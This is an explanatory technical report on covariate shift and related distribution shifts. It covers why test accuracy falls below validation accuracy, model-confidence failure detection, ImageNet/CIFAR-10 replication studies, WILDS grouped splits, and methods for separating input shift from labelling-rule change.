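# Covariate shift: why test accuracy falls below validation accuracy, and why model confidence then misses errors

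## What covariate shift is and what a failure detector does

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a predictive model receives while the rule linking those inputs to the correct answers stays the same. Statisticians call inputs "covariates". Covariate shift is one of several reasons a model that performs well during development may perform worse elsewhere. It can also make the model's confidence a poor guide to its mistakes.

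The models in this report are mostly classifiers, which take an input x, such as a chest scan, and output a label y, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers usually split their labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the role of each. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, and the validation set to monitor learning and guard against overfitting, which is a fit so close to the training examples that the model fails on others. They use the test set only after training, to measure performance on unseen data. If all three sets are drawn at random from one pool, validation and test accuracy should roughly agree. They may differ more when the test data come from another hospital or a later year, as they often do.

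A joint distribution, written p(x, y), gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. The *source distribution* is the one that the training and validation data come from, and the *target distribution* is the one that the test or deployment data come from. Any joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is the labelling rule, which gives the probability of each label for a given input. In the other factorization, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. The types of shift differ in which factor changes between source (pₛ) and target (pₜ).

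### Four types of shift

Suppose one hospital trains a classifier on its own chest scans to detect whether a patient has pneumonia, and a second hospital then installs it. Each type of shift can arise in this example.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change and the labelling rule does not:

pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), while pₛ(y|x) = pₜ(y|x)

The second hospital treats older patients, so more of its scans show scarring and enlarged hearts. A given scan would still have the same chance of having the label "pneumonia" at either hospital.

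**Label shift** reverses the roles. The labels become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before:

pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y), while pₛ(x|y) = pₜ(x|y)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier whose training data contain 0.1% positive cases. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on a scan in winter, but it has become far more common. The true rate may be above 5%, because a classifier fitted to the old rate tends to underestimate the new one. Label shift also changes p(y|x). If a hazy patch appears on 80% of scans with pneumonia and 5% of scans without it (again invented figures), a patient with a hazy patch has a 1.6% chance of having pneumonia when 0.1% of all patients have it, and a 46% chance when 5% do.

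**Concept shift** is a change in the labelling rule itself:

pₛ(y|x) ≠ pₜ(y|x)

The second hospital might apply a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that its radiologists would label the same scan differently. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres in an international project that use slightly different grading scales, or that rely on trainees where others rely on senior radiologists. They see no clear general remedy other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them. The pneumonia outbreak also changed p(y|x), so by the formula alone it is a concept shift too. But it is also a label shift, which keeps p(x|y) fixed, and a correction can use that.

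**New-class shift** means the target data contain classes the model was not trained to predict. The second hospital also receives patients with a collapsed lung, and the classifier has no output for that condition. Any label it gives those patients is either wrong or irrelevant to the collapsed lung.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in a 2000 paper, as Amos Storkey notes in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The book's preface defines covariate shift as above, as a change in the input distribution while p(y|x) stays the same. Storkey's example is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is, but not the risk for someone who keeps smoking exactly as before. *Anytime-Valid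 Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) still uses this strict definition, under the name "pure covariate shift".

### Which way the causes run

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give a reason to expect p(y|x) to stay the same when p(x) changes, if x causes y. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. In their example, genetic sequences differ between species, but the machinery that splices them is plausibly much the same.

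If the input causes the label, then p(y|x) is the mechanism, and a change in p(x) gives no reason to expect p(y|x) to change, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. In many tasks the label causes the input instead. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. The mechanism is then p(x|y), and label shift is the natural assumption, because p(y|x) follows from p(x|y) and p(y) by Bayes' rule and so changes whenever p(y) does.

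For medical images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion could change a radiologist's verdict, so the image causes that label. It could not change a biopsy result, because the laboratory examines tissue, and there the disease causes both the result and the look of the lesion. The same photographs can therefore belong to either kind of task, depending on where the labels came from. For the invented chest-scan classifier, the starting assumption would be covariate shift if the labels came from a radiologist's reading, and label shift if they came from a laboratory test.

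The test is not always conclusive. For example, developers often take labels from written radiology reports, which may rest on blood tests as well as on the image. The direction of causation hardly matters when each input allows only one label. In that case, according to the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the covariate-shift assumption holds even if the label causes the input. For example, the correct label for a clear photograph of a cat is still "cat" even if cats become rare.

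The way people collect data can also cause covariate shift, even when nothing in the world has changed. If a hospital leaves out scans based only on how they look, the remaining scans have a different p(x) but the same p(y|x), as Castro and colleagues show. If the choice also depends on the diagnosis, p(y|x) may change too.

### Mixed shifts and loose usage

Real shifts rarely involve only one type of change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume that p(x) and p(y|x) change together, and Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, write that joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a model to outline brain tumours on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of older patients, and then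 deploys it on ordinary clinical scanners. Image quality and patient age both change, and brain size and the frequency of each tumour type change with age.

Theorists have tried to relax the assumption that a shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies covariate shifts followed by label shifts, and the reverse, partly because critics had found either assumption alone insufficient for common tasks. For joint shifts in general, Choi lists no quantity that reliably stays fixed, so correcting for them requires a further assumption.

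Misidentifying the type of shift can waste a lot of work. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that works well at the hospital where it was developed but badly at another. The inputs visibly differ between the two hospitals, so investigators apply the standard remedy for covariate shift. They give each source example an importance weight, the ratio pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), so that the weighted source data stand in for the target data. Accuracy barely improves, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient. The relation between readings and sepsis has changed, and the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

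The terminology is also least settled for changes of equipment. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Storkey treats such a change as a separate type, "domain shift", in which a hidden quantity stays the same but the way it translates into measurements changes. Castro and colleagues call the medical version "acquisition shift". Butler and colleagues give different imaging equipment as an example of a change in p(x|y). Yet *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names different scanners as a common cause of covariate shift. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) do too in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, where they apply the term to any shifted image that still belongs to one of the training classes, including artificially corrupted images.

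People in machine learning often use "covariate shift" more loosely, to mean "any change that preserves the labels", and the blog post *Dataset Shifts* objects to this usage. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, came from volunteers who copied characters printed on a form, so the label caused the image. Altering the images afterwards changes p(x|y), which is not covariate shift in the strict sense.

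Blurring a scan does not change the patient's diagnosis, but it can change p(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis given the image the model receives. If haze at the first hospital usually meant fluid in the lungs, and haze at the second usually means a badly focused machine, then two near-identical hazy images carry different probabilities of disease, even though every patient is labelled correctly. Experiments on blurred or noisy images are therefore informative about how models break, but they do not necessarily show what happens when p(y|x) is fixed.

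### How accuracy falls when the labelling rule stays fixed

Under strict covariate shift, accuracy can drop a long way without a single input changing its correct label. Write a(x) for the probability that the model's prediction is right at input x. It depends on the model and on p(y|x). Neither has changed, so a(x) has not changed either. Overall accuracy is the average of a(x) over the inputs that turn up:

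accuracy = Σ p(x) a(x)

Only the weights p(x) differ between source and target.

In an invented example, a model is right on 96% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones. Easy inputs make up 90% of the validation data but only 50% of the test data, so accuracy falls from 92.4% to 78%.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on each group | 96% | 60% | |
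| Share of validation data | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.4% |
| Share of test data | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.0% |

The model's accuracy on each group is unchanged, but it now makes 22 errors per hundred inputs instead of 7.6. The 14.4-point fall in accuracy is the increase in the share of hard inputs (40 points) multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups (36 points). If either were zero, accuracy would stay the same. If the test set had a larger share of easy inputs than the validation set, accuracy would rise. The calculation also assumes that the hard group contains the same mix of inputs in both sets. If the hard inputs at the second hospital are harder, the 78.0% estimate is too high.

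Why some inputs are hard is a separate matter, and the answer decides what can help.

Some inputs are inherently ambiguous. If 60% of patients with a certain faint shadow have pneumonia, and nothing else on the scan separates them from the other 40%, then no classifier using the scan alone can be right more than 60% of the time on these patients. More training data will not raise that limit, though extra information about the patients might.

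Other inputs have a clear answer that the model gets wrong because it fits them badly. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the learned rule may need adapting even when p(y|x) is fixed. Learning from limited data tends to favour simple functions that fit well where source inputs are plentiful, and the target inputs may lie elsewhere. Importance weights can help in this case, though Storkey, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, is sceptical of larger claims for them. He gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Weighting makes the line fit better where the test inputs lie. A model flexible enough to follow the whole curve would not need the weights, so in his view the benefit is computational. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a neural network using averages saved during training, can be a more mechanical source of misfit.

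Some inputs never appeared in training. For these, p(y|x) may be the same in principle, but the source data contain no evidence about it, and as Castro and colleagues note, nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation that the training data lack. Importance weights cannot fix this, because there are no source examples to weight. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. The data therefore lacked healthy older men, the people whom the test most needed to clear. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease.

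Cai and colleagues divide a loss of performance slightly differently, into parts caused by harder inputs that were common in training, a changed p(y|x), and inputs that were rare or absent in training. In one of their examples, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment scores 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The first part combines ambiguity with bad fit, since both appear as errors on familiar inputs. Telling them apart requires more information, such as several independent labels for the same input.

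### What a failure detector does

A failure detector is meant to flag predictions that are likely to be wrong so that a person can check them. It needs a **confidence score**, a number computed for each prediction that should be higher when the prediction is right. The standard choice is the **maximum softmax probability**. The last layer of a typical neural classifier produces one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to one. The model predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is the confidence score. With two classes, the score is always at least 0.5.

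The detector then compares the score with a **threshold**. It reports the prediction if the score is at or above the threshold and withholds it otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues write the rule in this form, which is used in selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. **Coverage** is the share of predictions that pass the threshold, and **selective risk** is the error rate among them.

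In the invented example, the model makes 76 errors on 1,000 validation scans. If 800 predictions pass the threshold and 24 of them are wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3%, compared with an error rate of 7.6% without a detector. The 200 withheld predictions contain the other 52 errors, but also 148 correct predictions that somebody now has to check. A higher threshold withholds more predictions, and it lowers selective risk only if the wrong predictions tend to have lower scores.

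**Calibration** is a different property. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of predictions that are correct at that score, so 80% of predictions scored 0.8 should be correct. A calibrated score can still be useless for catching errors. If the model gave every prediction a score of 0.924, its validation accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated on the validation data, but the score could not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Halving every score ruins calibration but keeps the predictions in the same order, so a threshold half as high selects the same predictions. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that setting a threshold requires a good ranking but not calibration. Calibration matters when people read the score as a probability.

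Failure detection also differs from spotting unusual inputs, although the two often overlap in practice. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unusual, but the classifier may label it correctly, in which case withholding the prediction gains nothing. The classifier can also mistake an ordinary photograph of a bear for an ape. The two aims coincide only under new-class shift, since either label would be wrong for a meerkat.

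**Model-based failure detection** here means using the model's own outputs or internal features to flag likely errors, without labels for the new data. The simplest method uses the maximum softmax probability. Another measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. A second radiologist's reading does not count as model-based. The score is available for every input and takes almost no extra computation. However, the score and the prediction come from the same parameters, fitted to the same source data, so an input that the model fits badly can receive both a wrong label and a high confidence score.

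## Measuring the gap and ruling out chance and overfitting

In the invented example, accuracy fell from 92.4% on the validation data to 78.0% on the test data. A changed distribution could explain this 14.4-point gap, but so could chance, repeated tuning on the validation set or poor labels. The developers can look for evidence of each of these other causes.

### Confidence intervals

Accuracy on n examples is an estimate of accuracy over the whole distribution. If the examples are independent and the accuracy is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. The interval is widest at an accuracy of 50%. For 10,000 test images it is then:

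1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.0098, or about ±1 point

An accuracy of 92% measured on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about ±0.5 points. With 1,000 scans in each set, the invented classifier has a validation accuracy of 92.4% ± 1.6 and a test accuracy of 78.0% ± 2.6. Adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap. The gap is 14.4 ± 3.0 points, so chance does not explain it. If the second hospital had supplied only 50 scans, the margin would be ±11.6 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from 3 to 26 points.

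This formula is an approximation that works poorly for small sets and for accuracies near 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is safer in those cases. Both methods assume that the examples are independent. If many scans come from the same patient, the set contains less information than n independent scans would, and the developers should resample whole patients to get an interval that reflects this.

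### Three parts of a gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's error rates on an old and a new test set into three parts. Call the old set S and its distribution D, and the new set S′ and its distribution D′. L is the error rate on whichever set or distribution the subscript names:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

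The brackets are, in order, the **adaptivity gap**, the **distribution gap** and the **generalisation gap**. The equation always holds, because L_D and L_D′ cancel. For the invented classifier, S is the validation set, D the source distribution, S′ the test set and D′ the target distribution. The left side is 7.6% − 22.0%, or −14.4 percentage points.

The generalisation gap is only sampling error, provided nobody used S′ to build or choose the model, and confidence intervals can quantify it. The adaptivity gap measures how much tuning on S has raised the model's accuracy on S above its accuracy on D. The distribution gap is the change in accuracy from D to D′. Because D covers labels as well as inputs, this gap includes every type of shift, including any change in how annotators assign labels.

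One model's scores on S and S′ cannot show whether adaptivity (tuning to S) or a changed distribution caused the gap, because the expected losses L_D and L_D′ are unknown. The developers can separate the two causes if they held back some scans from the first hospital and never used them for any decision. A score near 92% on those scans would rule out tuning as the cause, while a score near 78% would point to it.

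### How much tuning can inflate a score

Developers tune hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) by trying many values and keeping the model with the best validation score. The chosen model is usually good, but its score is also slightly inflated by chance on that particular validation set.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this luck using 36,000 models. In each run they split a dataset afresh, trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, and picked the model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between the two models' test accuracies. If the validation and test sets have the same size and distribution, then by symmetry the average gain equals the average amount by which the validation-selected model's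 validation score exceeds its test score.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the model. The largest gain was 2.8 points, on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. These figures come from random search over 30 settings, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who adjusts the model after seeing each score could overfit more. Still, a 14-point gap is far outside this range, although a gap of one or two points on a small dataset could fall within it.

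### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, so one would expect a large adaptivity gap on these benchmarks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers generally use its 50,000-image validation set as the test set. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

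For CIFAR-10, the team took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the images, a job paid students had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, the team gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the original period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, viewed grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a named class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its **selection frequency**. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the team could choose ten new images per class with a similar spread of selection frequencies. They then removed mislabelled images by hand.

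Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than the roughly ±1 point expected from chance.

| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| VGG-15 | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
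| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7%

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2%

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set. These slopes are the main evidence against overfitting. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same images. If that tuning had produced much of their advantage, the advantage would shrink on new images and the slopes would be below 1.

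A slope above 1 does not require the better models to be especially robust, however. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill s. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ makes every image harder by the same amount, but classifiers near 100% lose fewer points because the curve is flat there. For example, a shift of half a unit inside Φ takes one classifier from 98% to 94% and another from 85% to 70%. The line through those two has a slope of about 1.8, with no overfitting and no difference in robustness.

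The slope test would also miss tuning that inflated every model's score equally, and Recht and colleagues say they cannot exclude this. Fregonara and colleagues later found that tuning on the test set did raise all the models' scores by similar amounts, leaving the rankings almost unchanged. But the gains on CIFAR-10 were below 0.2 points, far smaller than the drops of 3 to 15 points on the rebuilt set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that a meta-analysis of machine-learning competitions found little sign of substantial overfitting, and that a reused test set is harder to overfit when the task has many classes.

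That leaves the distribution gap. To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same Flickr pool. The version matched to the original had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. The second version used only images with a selection frequency above 0.7, averaging 0.85, and models scored 3.2 points lower. The third used the most frequently selected images in each class, averaging 0.93, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three versions, even though all had been checked for correct labels.

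### A bias in the ImageNet replication

The matched version should have been about as easy as the original, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the selection frequencies.

An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it. Ten annotators give a rough estimate that is right on average, but what it implies about an image depends on where the image came from. ImageNet's creators had already discarded most unclear images, while the Flickr pool still contained many. A high estimate is therefore more likely to be above the true frequency by chance if the image came from Flickr.

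An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of annotators would select a clear image and 60% would select an unclear one. Clear images make up 80% of the original set but only 30% of the Flickr pool. Among images that exactly eight of ten annotators selected, Bayes' rule implies that about 87% from the original set are clear, compared with about 41% from Flickr. The true selection frequencies of these two groups average 86% and 72% respectively, although every image was measured at 80%. Replacing the original images with Flickr images that have the same measured frequency therefore makes the test set harder.

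Rechecking the same readings cannot reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time. The recorded flips are now the same for both piles, and only new flips would show the difference.

More annotators reduce the bias but never remove it. In a simplified version of the procedure, selection frequencies follow beta distributions with parameters α + 1 and β for ImageNet and α and β for Flickr. Matching with n annotators then produces a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) follows the intended ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the Flickr distribution. With α = β = 2, the Flickr share is 29% with ten annotators and 9% with forty.

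Engstrom and colleagues then collected new readings from 40 annotators per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the replicated ones 80.7%, whereas in the first experiment the replicated images had averaged slightly higher. Both averages were higher than in the first experiment, probably because the team paid more and screened its workers, but the workers could not tell which set an image came from. The bias also appeared in the first experiment's data, where matching with five annotators per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

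The team reweighted the replicated set to estimate the gap with properly matched images. When they used the new readings without correcting for noise, the estimated average gap fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Readings from forty annotators are still noisy, so they applied the jackknife, which estimates bias by recomputing the answer without each annotator in turn, and got 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points, their final estimate of the part of the gap that selection frequency does not explain.

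The other 8.1 points are still real errors, and they belong to the distribution gap because models make them on harder images. The remaining 3.6 points could come from differences between annotators, changes in what annotators accepted over the years, other changes in the images, or some overfitting. The correction also lowered the slope for ImageNet to 1.01 ± 0.09. This slightly weakens the original argument because the slope could now be a little below 1, but there is still no sign of the strong diminishing returns that heavy overfitting would produce.

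### Label quality

A wrong label can make a correct prediction count as an error. Wrong labels can therefore distort the gap between validation and test accuracy if they are more common in one set than in the other. If they are equally common in both, they lower both accuracies and may leave the gap about the same.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have one official label, so a model that names another object is marked wrong. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this explains much of the ImageNet drop. Using newer annotations, they found several valid labels on about 48% of the replicated images and 16% of the originals. Across 315 models, the drop was 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When they accepted any valid label, it shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models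 lost less than one point. The drop was smaller still, between 0 and 6 points, when they scored whether a model ranks all the valid labels near the top. That score gives equal weight to groups of images with one label, two labels and so on, so the replicated set's larger share of images with several labels doesn't affect the comparison.

The contrast between 48% and 16% is doubtful because the two sets of labels came from separate annotation projects. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, found several valid labels on 34.4% and 30.0% of images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the original validation set from scratch and found several valid labels on 33.3% of images, about double the 16% in the comparison. Some of the apparent difference between the sets may therefore come from how thoroughly the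 annotators looked for additional labels.

Volkov and colleagues also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of images showed no ImageNet class. For the replicated set, they estimated at least 436 wrong labels among 10,000 images, based on images where two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label. This estimate assumes that the models behave alike on both sets. Because it is only a lower bound, it does not establish which set has the worse labels.

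For the invented classifier, the practical check is to have the same radiologists relabel a random sample of scans from both hospitals, without knowing where each scan came from or what its first label was. Relabelling only the classifier's errors would be quicker but biased, because it could remove errors from the count but never add any.

### Random and grouped splits

Even a large, well-labelled validation set that nobody has tuned on can give a misleading accuracy figure if it shares too much with the training data. A random split of medical scans puts scans from the same hospitals, machines and sometimes patients in both the training and validation sets, so it measures how the model will do on more scans of that kind. A grouped split keeps all the examples from a given hospital, site or period in the same set, which tests the model on a group it has not seen.

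The Camelyon17 data in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, show how much this matters. The task is to tell whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Models trained on three of the hospitals and faced three kinds of evaluation patch:

| Evaluation patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over 10 training runs (points) |
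|---|---|---|
| Other patches from the training slides | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| A fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| A fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 |

A team with only the random split would have expected about 93% accuracy and might have got 70% at a new hospital. Testing at one extra hospital would not have given enough warning either, because accuracy at the fourth and fifth hospitals differs by almost 15 points. The benchmark's creators chose the fifth as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they used the fourth to decide when to stop training, which inflates its score. Each set contains equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a change in tumour frequency cannot explain the drop. Earlier work suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

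The validation split also affects which model developers choose. When the benchmark's creators tuned on patches from the training slides instead of the fourth hospital, validation accuracy rose to 98.7%, but accuracy at the fifth hospital fell to 65.8%.

The fifth hospital also shows how a confidence interval can understate uncertainty. With 85,054 patches, the simple formula gives an interval of about ±0.3 points. But the patches come from only ten slides, and accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Measuring the variation between runs requires retraining with different random seeds.

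Developers can split data by camera or date as well as by hospital. *WILDS* splits wildlife photographs by camera, and a score that weights all species equally fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones. It splits satellite images by date, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. The right split depends on how the model will be used. Splitting by hospital suits a model that will move to new hospitals, while splitting by date suits one that will stay where it is and be used on next year's patients. If the source data come from several hospitals, developers can hold out each in turn and report the full range of accuracies.

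A model may still do worse on a held-out group only because that group is harder for any model. For example, wheat heads are harder to count where the plants grow close together, even for a model trained on images from that region. *WILDS* therefore recommends keeping the evaluation data fixed and changing the training data. For Camelyon17, *WILDS* moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the gap came from what the models had not seen in training rather than from the difficulty of the patches.

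## Finding out whether the inputs or the labelling rule changed

Once the developers have ruled out chance, tuning and poor labels, the distribution gap remains. It may come from a change in the inputs, p(x), the labelling rule, p(y|x), or both. If only the inputs changed, the source labels still apply, and reweighting the source data may be enough. If the labelling rule changed, some source labels are misleading, and the developers need new labels or more information about each input. Telling the two causes apart takes some labelled target data, though often less than training a new model would. In the invented example, the developers have 1,000 labelled scans from the second hospital.

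The first check is whether both sites use the same list of classes. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier with six tumour subtypes on 987 patients whose annotators had used only five, so every prediction of the sixth subtype counted as an error. Restricting the classifier to those five raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7% without retraining. The list of classes has to come from the documentation, because a standard method for estimating class frequencies from unlabelled predictions still assigned 7.5% of patients to the sixth subtype.

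### Telling source inputs from target inputs

The next test needs only inputs. The developers pool inputs from both hospitals, mark each one as source or target, and train a classifier to predict the mark. This source-versus-target classifier is also called a **domain classifier**. Its output π(x) estimates the probability that input x came from the target. With equal numbers from each side, the ideal output is:

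π(x) = pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x))

If the two input distributions are identical, no domain classifier can beat 50% accuracy on inputs held out from its training. In the invented example, easy scans make up 90% of the validation data and 50% of the test data. The best rule based on difficulty alone is to guess "second hospital" for every hard scan and "first hospital" for every easy one. This is right for 90% of the first hospital's scans and 50% of the second's, so its accuracy is 70%. Instead of accuracy, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a random target input gets a higher score than a random source input. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026) uses the AUC to measure how much sensor readings from cattle differed between 2024 and 2025.

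A high score shows that the inputs differ, but the difference may be harmless. If the second hospital prints its name in the corner of every scan, a domain classifier could reach 100% even though the pneumonia classifier ignores the corner. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, simulated a shift in two features, one of which affected neither the model nor the label. Three standard tests flagged both. Some shifts even improve performance, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why did the Model Fail?*

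A domain classifier score near 50% is also inconclusive. The classifier may be too weak to find a real difference in the inputs, or the labelling rule may have changed while the inputs stayed the same.

With labelled target data, the developers can train a second domain classifier that uses the label as well as the input. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) builds a measure on this idea. Let Z record whether an example is from the source or the target, and let I be mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then:

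I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

I(Z; X) measures how much the inputs differ, and I(Z; Y|X) measures how much the labelling rule differs. If the label helps to predict where an example came from (Z) even when the input is known, p(y|x) must have changed. Training one model on each side, swapping them and comparing their errors can make pure covariate shift look like a changed rule, because each swapped model makes extra errors on inputs unlike its training data. The two-classifier measure avoids this problem, but it does not show how many errors the change caused.

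### Splitting the loss into three terms

Cai and colleagues measure the drop in performance directly. Rₛ(x) is the model's expected loss at input x when labels follow the source rule, and Rₜ(x) is its expected loss when they follow the target rule. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, these are error rates.

The developers can only compare Rₛ(x) with Rₜ(x) at inputs that occur on both sides. Cai and colleagues therefore define a **shared distribution**, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the source and the target. They then write the increase in loss, E_target[Rₜ] − E_source[Rₛ], as the sum of three terms, where E is an average over the named input distribution:

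Harder inputs: E_shared[Rₛ] − E_source[Rₛ]

Changed rule: E_shared[Rₜ − Rₛ]

New inputs: E_target[Rₜ] − E_shared[Rₜ]

The sum always holds, because the averages over the shared distribution cancel.

The **harder-inputs term** keeps the source labelling rule and changes only the mix of inputs. It is large if the inputs common to the source and target data are harder for the model than the source inputs as a whole. The source data already contain labelled examples of these inputs, so the suggested fix is to refit the model with more weight on them. Reweighting will not help if the inputs are inherently ambiguous.

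The **changed-rule term** measures the effect of changing the labelling rule while the inputs stay fixed. If it is large, the developers can label new target data and retrain, or look for a missing feature that would make the rule the same in the source and target data. A change that suits the model makes the term negative, and good and bad changes can cancel, so the rule may have changed even if the term is near zero.

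The **new-inputs term** is large when the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source. The fix is to collect and label more of those inputs. Because this term uses the target labelling rule, it also includes errors caused by any change in the rule for those inputs.

### Estimating the shared distribution

Cai and colleagues choose this density for the shared distribution, up to a constant:

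p_shared(x) ∝ pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x))

It is small wherever either density is small, and it equals both if they are the same. Nobody can draw examples from it directly, but the domain classifier supplies weights that make the existing examples stand in for it. If α is the target's share of the pooled data, the weights are:

source example: π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]

target example: (1 − π(x)) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]

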